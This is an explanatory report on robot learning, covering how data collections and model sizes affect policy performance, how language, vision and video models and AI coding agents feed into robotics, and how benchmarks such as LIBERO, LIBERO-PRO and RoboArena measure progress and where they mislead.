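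Generalist AI also compared models of different sizes. A model with one billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more training, while models with six and seven billion kept improving. The company calls this a "phase transition". The threshold could lie anywhere between one and six billion parameters. The result is compatible with Lin and colleagues' finding that a larger movement network didn't help, since they trained on a few thousand demonstrations and a small network may have had enough capacity to learn them all.

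GEN-1 followed in April 2026. Generalist reports an average success rate of 99%, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a version without the initial training. The averages match the three tasks for which it shows all three results:

| Task | No initial training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

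Generalist used about one hour of robot data for each GEN-1 result. But it changed almost everything else between the two models, using more recordings (over half a million hours) and more compute, and adding new training methods, reinforcement learning, human guidance and new ways of running the model.

More data alone can't plausibly explain the gain. The collection grew about 1.85-fold while the error fell from 36% to 1%, and explaining that drop by data alone would require an exponent α of 5.8. With α at 0.3, the error would have fallen only to 30%, and with Lin and colleagues' highest exponent, only to 21%. Most of the improvement must have come from the other changes or from their interaction with the data.

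Generalist ran all these tests itself and reports no outside check. It also says that not every task it tried reached 99%.

### Human video

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robots can learn from video of people at work. The team, from NVIDIA and two American universities, used 20,854 hours of first-person video from homes, shops and workshops. Software estimated how people's wrists and fingers moved and converted those motions into movements of a robot hand with 22 joints.

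Researchers trained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of video, then trained each one further on the same robot demonstrations, with at most 100 for each of five tasks. The tasks included unscrewing bottle caps and moving liquid with a syringe. The average completion score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The shortfall from a perfect score fell from 0.70 to 0.29 as the data increased twentyfold, which gives a power-law exponent of 0.29. This estimate uses only the two end points, and each score rests on about 100 attempts.

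For prediction error, Zheng and colleagues fitted a different formula:

L = 0.024 − 0.003·ln(D)

L is the squared prediction error, and it falls by about 0.002 each time D doubles. The paper defines D in hours, but L would then turn negative at about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. D is probably in thousands of hours, but even then L would reach zero at about three million hours, so the line has to flatten before that.

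Zheng and colleagues see no evidence of diminishing returns up to 20,000 hours of video. By their formula, each doubling of the data helps equally, so each additional hour helps less. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours helps exactly as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but takes ten times as much additional video.

Other companies report similar gains. In July 2026, Xiaomi (2026) presented a model that first learned from 100,000 hours of people using hand-held grippers. Its scaling experiment was smaller, with 2,500 to 20,000 hours of data and models of two to ten billion parameters, according to 三北 (2026) in *小米扔深水炸弹* ("Xiaomi drops a depth charge"). The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models* reports that success in unfamiliar surroundings rose from about 25% to 75% with more data, and that larger models helped less. If that rise occurred between 2,500 and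 20,000 hours, the exponent is 0.53. If the top rate required all 100,000 hours, it is 0.30.

Xiaomi has released its code and model, so other laboratories can test the model, but they would also need the recordings to repeat the scaling experiment. The company's own tests show how noisy such results can be. ETV Bharat's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports an average success rate across four tasks of 75% with under ten hours of demonstrations per task and 85% with under 40. But success at refilling a printer fell from 70% to 60% with the additional demonstrations.

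In August, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2, which learned from over a million hours of first-person video. The company says this initial training raised the success rate on precise manufacturing tasks from 20% to between 80% and 90%, with later training data unchanged. This is the right comparison, but the source is a press release.

An open project may make such claims easier to check. Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a published recipe for training on 50,000 hours of human video. After further training on robot data, the model was tested in simulation, where it succeeded in 92% of attempts in tidy scenes and 69% in randomly varied ones.

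### How fast the collections grow

Robotics has no stock of recordings comparable to the text on the internet, so people have to record the data. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the sizes of two robot data collections in an editorial, *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025). *EgoDex* (2025) describes a smaller set of videos in which a headset tracked people's hands.

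| Date | Collection | Hours | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | *EgoDex* | 829 | People handling objects at tables, with tracked hands |
| August 2025 | Largest remote-control dataset, according to Goldberg | About 8,800 | Robots steered by people |
| August 2025 | Ambi Robotics, according to Goldberg | About 193,000 | Working robots that sort packages |
| November 2025 | GEN-0 | 270,000 | People wearing recording devices |
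| February 2026 | EgoScale | 20,854 | First-person video with estimated hand movements |
| April 2026 | GEN-1 | Over 500,000 | People wearing recording devices |
| July 2026 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 100,000 and 7,200 | People with hand-held grippers; robots in homes |
| August 2026 | DYNA-2 | Over 1,000,000 | First-person video |
| November 2026 | Open-HumanWAM | 50,000 | First-person video with labelled hand movements |

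The six-week doubling time implied by a line from EgoDex to DYNA-2 is meaningless, because the line compares a research dataset of precisely tracked hands with a company's collection of plain video. Much of the growth came from a one-off switch to cheaper recordings. Recordings of robots remain scarcer, though Davison reports in *The data gap that's holding back robotics* that the data company Scale AI collected more than 100,000 hours of robotics data within a year.

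Generalist's collection is the only one in the table with figures for two dates. It grew from 270,000 to over 500,000 hours in five months, a doubling time of about 5.6 months. But in November 2025 the company was adding 10,000 hours a week, and that rate alone would have brought the collection close to half a million hours by April. So the two figures fit steady growth about as well as exponential growth. If the collection kept doubling every 5.6 months, error would halve every 19 months at α = 0.3, but at a steady 10,000 hours a week, the next halving would take almost nine years.

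### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg argues that data for general-purpose robots will take a very long time to collect. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images behind a modern vision-language model. In August 2025, the largest set of recordings from remote-controlled robots that he knew of held about one year of data. He writes that at that rate, a robot with as much training data as ChatGPT is 100,000 years away.

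His estimate of the reading time holds up. According to Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot*, the biggest models learn from tens of trillions of tokens. Reading 20 trillion tokens at 300 a minute would take about 127,000 years.

The waiting time depends on two much less certain assumptions. One is that collection stays at its 2025 rate. At Generalist's steady 10,000 hours a week, collecting 100,000 years of recordings would take roughly 1,700 years. If the amount of data doubled every year instead, one year of recordings would grow to 100,000 years in about 17 years.

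Goldberg also assumes that a robot needs as much data as a current language model. GPT-3, which could learn new language tasks from a few examples, trained on about 300 billion tokens, or some 1,900 years of reading. DYNA-2's million hours of video come to 114 years, about a seventeenth as long. But an hour of reading is hardly comparable to an hour of folding towels, and nobody knows how many hours of data a general-purpose robot needs. Epoch AI also cites scarce data to explain why robot models use only about 1% of frontier compute, an explanation that would be weaker if robots turned out to need little data.

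Goldberg proposes collecting data by putting robots to work and recording what they do. Engineers would combine learning with conventional methods such as geometric motion planning, so that the robots are reliable enough to sell before they can do a wide range of tasks. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years (about 200,000 hours) of data this way while sorting over 100 million packages. Revenue from working robots covers the cost of collecting the data, but most of the robots repeat one job in one kind of place. Although the packages vary, Lin and colleagues' results suggest that such recordings will be of little use for training a robot to work in a kitchen.

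Goldberg is sceptical of learning from video. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but he thinks recovering exact finger movements from flat images is extremely difficult. EgoScale is evidence against a strict version of this objection, because its software also made noisy estimates of finger movements from ordinary cameras, and the robots still improved as the amount of video increased. But those cameras were on people's heads, which gives a much better view of the hands than most YouTube videos do. The robots also still needed demonstrations of their own. When Zheng and colleagues added 50 hours of human recordings and four hours of robot recordings made with matching cameras, one robot demonstration and 100 human ones were enough for an 88% success rate at folding shirts.

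Goldberg accepts that simulation works for walking and flying but calls it notoriously unreliable for manipulation, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. Vedder is more hopeful in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*. He expects robots to learn first from many demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning in simulators modelled on real scenes. This is a proposed research agenda, and contact is still difficult to simulate.

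Another approach is to get more out of each hour of data. Ben Levin of Scale AI told Davison that his company adds notes on the purpose of each movement, its steps and where it failed. Generalist expects broad initial training to reduce what each new task requires. Its August 2026 paper, *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, describes a model that attempts a task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without further training. The model's success rate averaged 59% across ten short tasks. It rose to 83% after ten small rounds of training on five minutes of recordings per task.

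Humanoid Guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning* points out that the company's announcement included no independent validation. If GEN-1.5 can learn a task from one example, as the company claims, that reduces the data needed for each additional task, but not the large collection needed first. Generalist had already trained the model on its recordings for more than eight months.

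## What robots gain from progress in language and vision models

Robotics laboratories can use progress in language and vision models to make up for some of the data they lack. They can build a policy on a model already trained on pictures, text or video. They can also have a general AI system such as Claude do part of the engineers' work, for example writing rewards, simulated scenes or control code. Language models are improving very quickly, but only part of that improvement carries over to robots.

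### How fast language models improve

Algorithmic progress in language models usually means a fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, reviews estimates of how fast this happens. His best guess is a tenfold fall each year, or a halving every 3.6 months, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold a year.

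A common way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a level of ability, list the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fit a line to their compute over time. Few models qualify, so a single pair can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with around a fifth of the compute, which would imply a 244-million-fold gain (5^12) in a year. Estimates also depend on the method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses three methods and gets 6, 10 and 20 times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60 times by weighting the ability levels subjectively, while the median level gives 16 times.

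*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates into an efficiency gain of about 2.5 times a year (range 1.5 to 7.5). The gain is mainly in the compute needed to run a model, which matters for robots with small onboard computers.

None of these rates applies directly to robots, because a laboratory that is short of recordings gains little when a training run needs a tenth as much compute.

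Better data also explains much of the progress in language models, according to Ho. AI companies filter web text, generate synthetic text for the skills they want, and train small models to imitate large ones. DistilBERT, an early model trained by imitation, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Robotics has little data to filter, and no robot model yet has enough general skill to be a comparable teacher.

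The gains also depend on the amount of training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares a modern Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of over 20,000 times, but this extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which stopped at 10^18. The same trend would give a robot training run of 10^21 FLOP only about an eighth of that gain. Robot policies built on current language models already contain a Transformer, so they can't gain from the switch again.

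### From an image and an instruction to a movement

Many recent manipulation policies are vision-language-action models. Engineers make them by further training a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text, to output movements. In *StarVLA-α*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a vision-language-action model with as few parts as possible, which makes it easy to follow.

Suppose a robot is told to "put the cup on the shelf". The camera image and the instruction go into Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba with four billion parameters. The model divides both into tokens and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Ye and colleagues add one more token, reserved for the action. As the data pass through the model's layers, this token takes in information from the image and the words, so by the last layer it can reflect where the cup is and where it should go.

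A small network then converts the action token into a short series of movements. For a single arm, each movement typically consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. The program converts these to physical units, and the robot's own controller works out how to drive each motor. As a formula, the policy is

movements = MLP(VLM(image, instruction, action token))

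VLM is the vision-language model and MLP is the small network. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same design and trains all the parameters by imitation learning. Less than 1% of the parameters are new, and the rest come from the VLM.

On 24 simulated tasks for a humanoid, StarVLA-α succeeded in 53.8% of attempts, compared with 47.6% for Nvidia's GR00T-N1.6 and 37.0% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Unlike the other two models, StarVLA-α had not first learned from large robot datasets. When Ye and colleagues replaced its small output network with each of three more elaborate ones, the success rate fell to 52.8%, 48.9% and 45.0%. Training one model on the combined data from four sets of simulated tests raised the rate to 57.3%.

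Ye and colleagues conclude that a strong vision-language model with a simple output network is enough for good performance. But they trained each policy on demonstrations from the same set of tests used to evaluate it, so earlier robot data had less to add than it might in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### What a pretrained model adds

Pretraining helps robot policies. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026) reports that training them from scratch, instead of starting from a pretrained vision-language model, lowered performance by more than 20% on every benchmark.

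A better vision-language model does not reliably make a better robot policy. Zhang and colleagues turned 24 models, including fine-tuned versions, into policies and tested them in three simulators, but not on physical robots. Pretraining helped consistently, but a model's general ability did not predict well how it would perform as a robot policy. In some environments, Kosmos-2, released in 2023, beat Qwen2.5-VL, released in 2025. Extra training in skills that seem useful for robots, such as pointing at objects and judging depth, did not reliably help either. The main weakness was in the part of the model that processes images. Training that part on robot movements improved the results, while changes to the language part mattered less.

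These results suggest that robots get most of the benefit when a laboratory first switches to a pretrained model. A policy that already starts from a capable model may gain little from next year's version, even if language models become ten times as efficient every year.

Video models might contribute more, because captioned pictures contain little information about how things move. *mimic-video* (2025) describes a policy built on a video model whose parameters stay fixed. The video model uses the camera image and the instruction to predict, in compressed form, what should happen next, and a smaller network turns this prediction into movements. *mimic-video* claims that the policy is ten times as sample-efficient as standard vision-language-action designs. If a laboratory's robot data double every year, needing a tenth as much data is equivalent to about 40 months of data growth. That would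 be a large gain, but it would recur only if later video models further reduced the need for robot data.

*Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, reports an 18.6% relative improvement on a simulated test for Video Prediction Policy, another video-based method. This figure measures task performance, so it isn't directly comparable to the earlier figure for data savings.

The borrowed models are still fairly small. Physical Intelligence's π0 used a vision-language model with three billion parameters, and the robot maker Figure's Helix uses one with seven billion, as ameliakmichael notes. StarVLA-α used one with four billion in 2026. Most of the models Zhang and colleagues tested had between one and ten billion parameters. The largest had 30 billion, but it uses only about three billion at a time. The survey also describes DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter policy that was developed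 from a video model and predicts future images and movements together. Some robot models have therefore grown, but laboratories have generally not moved to frontier-sized models.

### AI systems that write rewards and control code

In 2023, researchers from Nvidia and several universities used a system called Eureka to show that a language model could design rewards for robots. GPT-4 wrote several versions of the reward code, and the system trained a policy with each version in simulation. GPT-4 then revised the code based on the results. Its rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

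*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models could train policies for simulated legged robots. Each model had four hours and a graphics card, and could choose the reward, the training environment and the network design. GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview trained the best policies, and newer Claude models generally did better than older ones. But no model got the Unitree G1 humanoid to stand up from the ground even once.

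Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested whether Claude helps people program a robot. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. Each team had a day to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with its own control program, and finally without human control.

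The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. Claude helped most with connecting a computer to the robot and reading its sensors. The team without Claude believed incorrect advice online, gave up on the easiest connection method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. Once connected to the camera, that team was faster at writing a control program and at working out how to track the robot's position, but its program was harder to use because it showed occasional still images instead of live video.

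*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reported in June 2026 on a second phase in which Claude Opus 4.7 did the programming tasks alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. The table gives the model's average times over three trials.

| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Claude Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that all three completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
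| Five tasks, including detecting the ball | Did not complete all five | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Fetching the ball without human control | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The twofold difference between the human teams is weak evidence, because there was only one team with Claude and one without, and the difference could reflect who was on each. The researchers also used Claude every day, so working without it probably slowed them more than it would have slowed people who had never relied on it. The 19-fold difference between Opus 4.7 and the team with Claude is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but it mostly concerns ordinary programming, and none of the tasks required training a policy to control the robot's joints.

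Fetching the ball was still too difficult for Opus 4.7, which got the robot behind the ball but could not control the push well enough. A researcher with more robotics experience than the original volunteers did program the robot to fetch the ball. Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models could probably do so too, given more time and better supporting software.

Faster programming speeds up only part of a robotics project. If programming takes half the time and work with physical robots the other half, a 19-fold speed-up in programming makes the whole project 1.9 times as fast. Further improvements in programming could not make the project more than twice as fast as it was originally.

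### Whether frontier models could bypass robot data

ameliakmichael thinks robotics currently depends little on frontier models but argues that this could change abruptly. A sufficiently capable model might build simulations with realistic friction, infer hand movements missing from existing videos, or invent a better training method. It might also control robots itself or direct smaller policies that do. A laboratory could then train a much better robot soon after the release of a new AI model, without first collecting years of recordings. Forecasts based on the growth of robot data would not predict such a jump.

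Frontier models are not yet good at controlling robots directly. Berman and colleagues had them move a simulated arm in kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 5.5% of attempts, and several models never did. The models are also too slow for legged robots, which need about 83 commands a second to keep their balance. Each command took the models 2.5 to 5 seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while each model chose its next one.

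Better tools can make a large difference. When Mythos Preview could mark a point on the camera image and get back what was there and how far away it was, its success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. The models also did much better when they supervised MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model, and could accept or change its movements. MolmoAct did better without them on familiar tasks, but the strongest models sometimes succeeded on three new tasks that it could not complete alone. These results may already understate what frontier models can do, because GPT-6 Astra, which leads the capability ranking in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, came out after the tests.

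The main objection is that robots may need physical data that more computing cannot replace. ameliakmichael takes this possibility seriously and notes that coding agents, though useful elsewhere, have not yet greatly accelerated robotics. Better AI models would also not remove hardware limits such as weak grippers.

Tadepalli's model of AI research helps to show what the disagreement is about. In the model, AI systems can do some research tasks and only people can do the rest. However efficient the AI systems become, total research output cannot exceed

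L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

L is the number of human researchers and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. σ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another. If AI can do half the tasks, output can at most double when σ is 0, and can grow almost sixfold when σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's main value for AI research.

The model does not cover robotics, but the same reasoning applies if α stands for the work that AI can do on a computer and the remaining tasks include trials on physical robots. If good simulations can replace most of those trials, σ is high and better AI could greatly speed up robotics. If engineers can only find out whether a policy works by running it on a real robot, σ is close to zero and progress is limited by how fast they can run trials.

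A policy that learned to fold cloth entirely in AI-built simulations and then worked on a physical robot without new recordings would be strong evidence for a bypass.

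## What robot benchmarks show and where they mislead

Cheaper compute, more recordings and better pretrained models matter only if robots do tasks better. Researchers usually measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. On the most popular simulated benchmark, the share of failed attempts fell from about 24% to 3% within eight months. But many of the same policies fail when testers move the camera or the object.

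### From demonstrations to a score

LIBERO, released in 2023, is the benchmark that developers of vision-language-action models report most often. It gives a simulated arm four groups of ten tasks. The first group varies the arrangement of the objects, the second varies the object to pick up, and the third varies the goal. The fourth contains longer tasks with several steps. A typical instruction is to pick up the black bowl next to the ramekin and place it on the plate.

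A laboratory usually trains its policy on 50 demonstrations of each task, then tests it 50 times on each of the 40 tasks, for a total of 2,000 attempts. The objects start in slightly different positions each time. A program reads their positions from the simulator and counts a success if, for example, the bowl is on the plate before time runs out. The score is the percentage of successes.

Laboratories vary this procedure. *Harness VLA* (2026) reports results from 400 attempts instead of 2,000. *Dual-Source Latent Memory Weaving for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested its policy after every 1,000 training steps and kept the version that did best in validation. Choosing the best version inflates its score if the laboratory uses the same attempts to choose and grade it. If 20 versions of a policy all have a true success rate of 97% and each gets 500 attempts, the best will typically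 score over 98% by luck.

Even so, other groups can mostly reproduce published LIBERO scores. *vla-eval* (2026) describes a rerun of six published models, each scoring within 2.1 percentage points of its reported result.

### Percentages and log-odds

A success rate that doubled every year from 20% would hit its 100% ceiling in the third year. A gain of one percentage point also means more near the top of the scale than in the middle. To compare gains at different levels, statisticians convert the success rate p to log-odds:

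log-odds = ln(p/(1 − p))

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds, or the number of successes per failure. At 50% there is one success per failure, so the log-odds are 0. At 60% there are 1.5, and the log-odds are 0.41. The log-odds are 3.89 at 98%, where there are 49 successes per failure, and 4.60 at 99%, where there are 99. Going from 98% to 99% therefore adds 0.70 to the log-odds, more than the 0.41 added by going from 50% to 60%. It halves the number of failures, while going from 50% to 60% reduces them by a fifth.

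The log-odds of success have no upper limit. If they rise at a steady rate, the odds grow exponentially and the success rate follows an S-curve. Near 100% success, each 0.69 increase in log-odds roughly halves the failure rate, so benchmark scores could confirm or contradict a claim of exponential progress.

Even after conversion to log-odds, scores on an almost solved benchmark are a poor measure of progress. If at least 1% of attempts fail however good the policy is, the failure rate can't keep halving. Random error in the log-odds also grows as the success rate nears 100%. The standard error, which measures it, is about 1/√(n·p·(1 − p)) for n attempts at a success rate of p. With 2,000 attempts, that is 0.04 at a success rate of 50% and 0.20 at 98.7%.

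### LIBERO and CALVIN, 2024 to 2026

CALVIN is an older simulated benchmark that separates training from testing more strictly. In its usual version, engineers train a policy in three environments and test it in a fourth. The robot gets five instructions in a row, and its score, out of 5, is the average number it completes before its first failure.

| Benchmark | Model | Model first published | Score | Log-odds |
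|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | OpenVLA | June 2024 | 76.5% | 1.18 |
| LIBERO | π0 | October 2024 | 94.2% | 2.79 |
| LIBERO | OpenVLA-OFT | February 2025 | 97.1% | 3.51 |
| LIBERO | X-VLA | October 2025 | 98.1% | 3.94 |
| LIBERO | SimVLA | February 2026 | 98.6% | 4.25 |
| LIBERO | ThinkWAM | November 2026 | 98.7% | 4.33 |
| CALVIN | X-VLA | October 2025 | 4.43 of 5 | – |
| CALVIN | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | February 2026 | 4.75 of 5 | – |

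The first three LIBERO scores appear in *LIBERO-Plus*, by Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025). X-VLA's scores come from *vla-eval*, and SimVLA's come from the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models*. *ThinkWAM* (2026) reports 1,974 successes in 2,000 attempts. The second CALVIN score comes from Wizwand, a website that collects results from papers.

The failure rate on LIBERO fell from 23.5% to 2.9% between June 2024 and February 2025, halving about every 2.7 months. It then fell to 1.3% by November 2026, halving about every 18 months. The second rate is very uncertain, because Wizwand also lists an average success rate of 99.3%. That is a failure rate of 0.7%, which would make the halving time since February 2025 about 10 months. The 1.3% and 0.7% failure rates differ by only 12 attempts in 2,000, and the scores of SimVLA and ThinkWAM differ by two attempts.

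If each of CALVIN's five instructions is equally likely to fail, X-VLA's score corresponds to a failure rate of about 4% per instruction, and Xiaomi's to 1.7%. This compares only two models, and X-VLA scored only 4.30 when other researchers reran it, so the difference is weak evidence of very fast progress over the four months.

Because LIBERO is saturated, laboratories also can't use it to show that earlier training on robot recordings helps a model. According to the survey, SimVLA and two other models reached scores like these without any such training.

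### Moved cameras, moved objects and nonsense instructions

LIBERO scores may also overstate skill, because the test tasks are nearly the same as the training tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the instruction, scene, objects and goal are identical, and only the starting positions shift a little. A policy can therefore succeed by repeating memorised movements.

Zhou and colleagues tested for this by changing the scenes and instructions. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle altogether, it grasped at the empty spot. It also carried out the usual movement when they changed the instruction to "xxx".

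Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark that varies objects, positions, instructions, tasks and surroundings. Models that had scored above 90% on LIBERO dropped to zero in some of these tests. With objects in new positions, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded at the tasks in the goal group, while the newer π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time. The team concludes that high LIBERO scores mostly reflect rote memorisation, and asks other researchers to stop relying on the standard test.

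Fei and colleagues made seven kinds of change and tested ten models. The table gives success rates in percent for five of the models and five of the changes.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Instruction rewritten | New lighting | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
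| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 70.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 34.3 |

Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest are large. They moved the camera up to twice as far away and swung it around the scene by up to 75 degrees. The score depends heavily on the size of the change. π0 still succeeded in 70% of their scenes with added or moved objects, partly because some of those scenes only gained objects that the robot could ignore.

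OpenVLA-OFT handled reworded instructions well, but not because it understood them. On the tasks that vary the object, it did about as well with the instruction left blank. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, its success rate fell almost to zero because it usually went for the original object. They conclude that high benchmark scores don't amount to real competence.

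Part of the weakness comes from uniform training data. When Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on over 20,000 recordings from varied scenes, its overall score on the altered tasks rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its score with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that variety matters more than repetition. But when the arm started in a different pose, the score rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

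Newer models still differ far more on the altered tasks than on the original ones. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested six released systems three times each. Average scores ranged from 96.5% to 98.1% on standard LIBERO. On tasks altered in six ways taken from LIBERO-Plus, excluding changes to language, they ranged from about 71% to 85%. π0.5 had the lowest standard score but was the most robust. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the highest standard score but averaged only 73.9% on the altered tasks, though Wang and colleagues have not yet verified that they ran it exactly as intended. Choosing a robot policy by its standard LIBERO score could therefore easily mean choosing a less robust one.

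### How LIBERO-PRO became easy

LIBERO-PRO, introduced in October 2025, was nearly solved about a year later, though by AI agents that write control programs for the robot rather than by trained policies. The agent described in *MARGIN* (2026) writes and revises these programs, and it succeeded in 98.2% of attempts across 80 LIBERO-PRO tasks. ASPIRE, the system it builds on, succeeded in 3,927 of 4,000 attempts. *SCOPE* (2026), which also uses an agent that writes programs, reports success rates of 99% or more on many LIBERO tasks with changed positions or goals.

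These results don't refute the findings of Zhou and colleagues, because the agents could use practice attempts at the altered tasks to revise their programs before the final test, while the policies in the original study had no such practice. The results show that the altered tasks can be learned, but leave open whether a robot can handle a change it has never practised.

High success rates on LIBERO-PRO also don't extend to longer household tasks. *VISTA* (2026) presents an agent that improves its own control software by exploring. Its average success rate rose from about 23% to 96.5% on four groups of LIBERO-PRO tasks. On multi-step kitchen tasks from RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark, it rose from 16.4% to 24.2% on one set and from 4.7% to 13.3% on a held-out set.

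### Household challenges and tests on physical robots

Household benchmarks leave much more room for improvement. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge asked teams to control a simulated robot through 50 long household tasks, and the winning entry scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) takes its estimate of the failure rate from Stanford's AI Index. Each figure describes a single point in time, so neither measures how fast robots are improving.

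Robots can also pass a test quickly without becoming reliable. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* interviews the designer of household challenges that included turning a key and spreading peanut butter. He had expected some of them to require a sense of touch. Physical Intelligence met them within months using cameras alone, and he admitted he had "wildly underestimated" what was possible. But Rivière and Denain put the company's average success rate on these tasks at around 52%. One successful run is enough to meet such a challenge, whereas a benchmark score also counts failed runs.

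Benchmarks on physical robots are harder to organise, because every laboratory has different lighting, tables and cups. Atreya, Pertsch and Lee (2025) treat this variety as an advantage in *RoboArena*. Evaluators at seven universities use the same type of robot arm but choose their own tasks. They run two policies on a task and compare them. The first round covered seven policies in more than 600 comparisons.

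The results go into a ranking like the Elo ratings in chess, as *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* explains. In the standard Elo formula, the probability that policy A beats policy B is

P = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A rating is a form of log-odds, since a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. But it only measures how a policy does against the others. If every policy improved by the same amount, the ratings would stay as they were.

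RoboArena depends on its evaluators' good faith. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams that volunteered as evaluators often didn't complete their assigned comparisons. A team could raise its own policy's rating by dropping comparisons that were going badly.

NVIDIA runs a simulated benchmark, RoboLab, and says its ranking correlates strongly with RoboArena's. In one of RoboLab's tests, π0 succeeded in 27 of 420 attempts, or 6.4%, compared with 94.2% on LIBERO. The tasks differ, and the version of π0 tested on LIBERO had been trained on demonstrations of the LIBERO tasks.

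Other real-robot benchmarks followed. Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) introduced *RoboChallenge*, a large-scale test of policies on physical robots, in October 2025. *RoboDojo* (2026) compares ten policies on 18 physical tasks and includes expert human operators, each with over 1,500 hours of practice at steering robots. Their scores provide a natural upper mark, which most benchmarks lack. *RoboColosseum* (2026) covers four types of robot and eight AI systems, three of which are general AI agents. It tests the systems with and without training on the tasks. RoboDojo and RoboColosseum date from July and November 2026, so neither has a record of scores over time yet.

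### What twenty attempts can tell

Robot trials are slow and someone has to reset the scene after each one, so many laboratories run only ten or twenty per task. Suppose a robot succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts. Its true success rate, the share it would reach over a very long run, could be well above or below 80%. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the range

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

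Here p is the observed success rate of 0.8, n is the number of attempts, 20, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from 58% to 92%, so a robot that fails two times in five and one that fails once in twelve could both produce this result.

Comparing two robots is harder still, because both results are uncertain. If two robots each have a true success rate of 70% and make 20 attempts, their results will differ by four or more successes over a fifth of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 90%, a laboratory needs about 200 attempts with each robot. To detect a difference between 98% and 99% with the same reliability, it needs about 2,300 attempts with each, slightly more than the usual LIBERO test provides.

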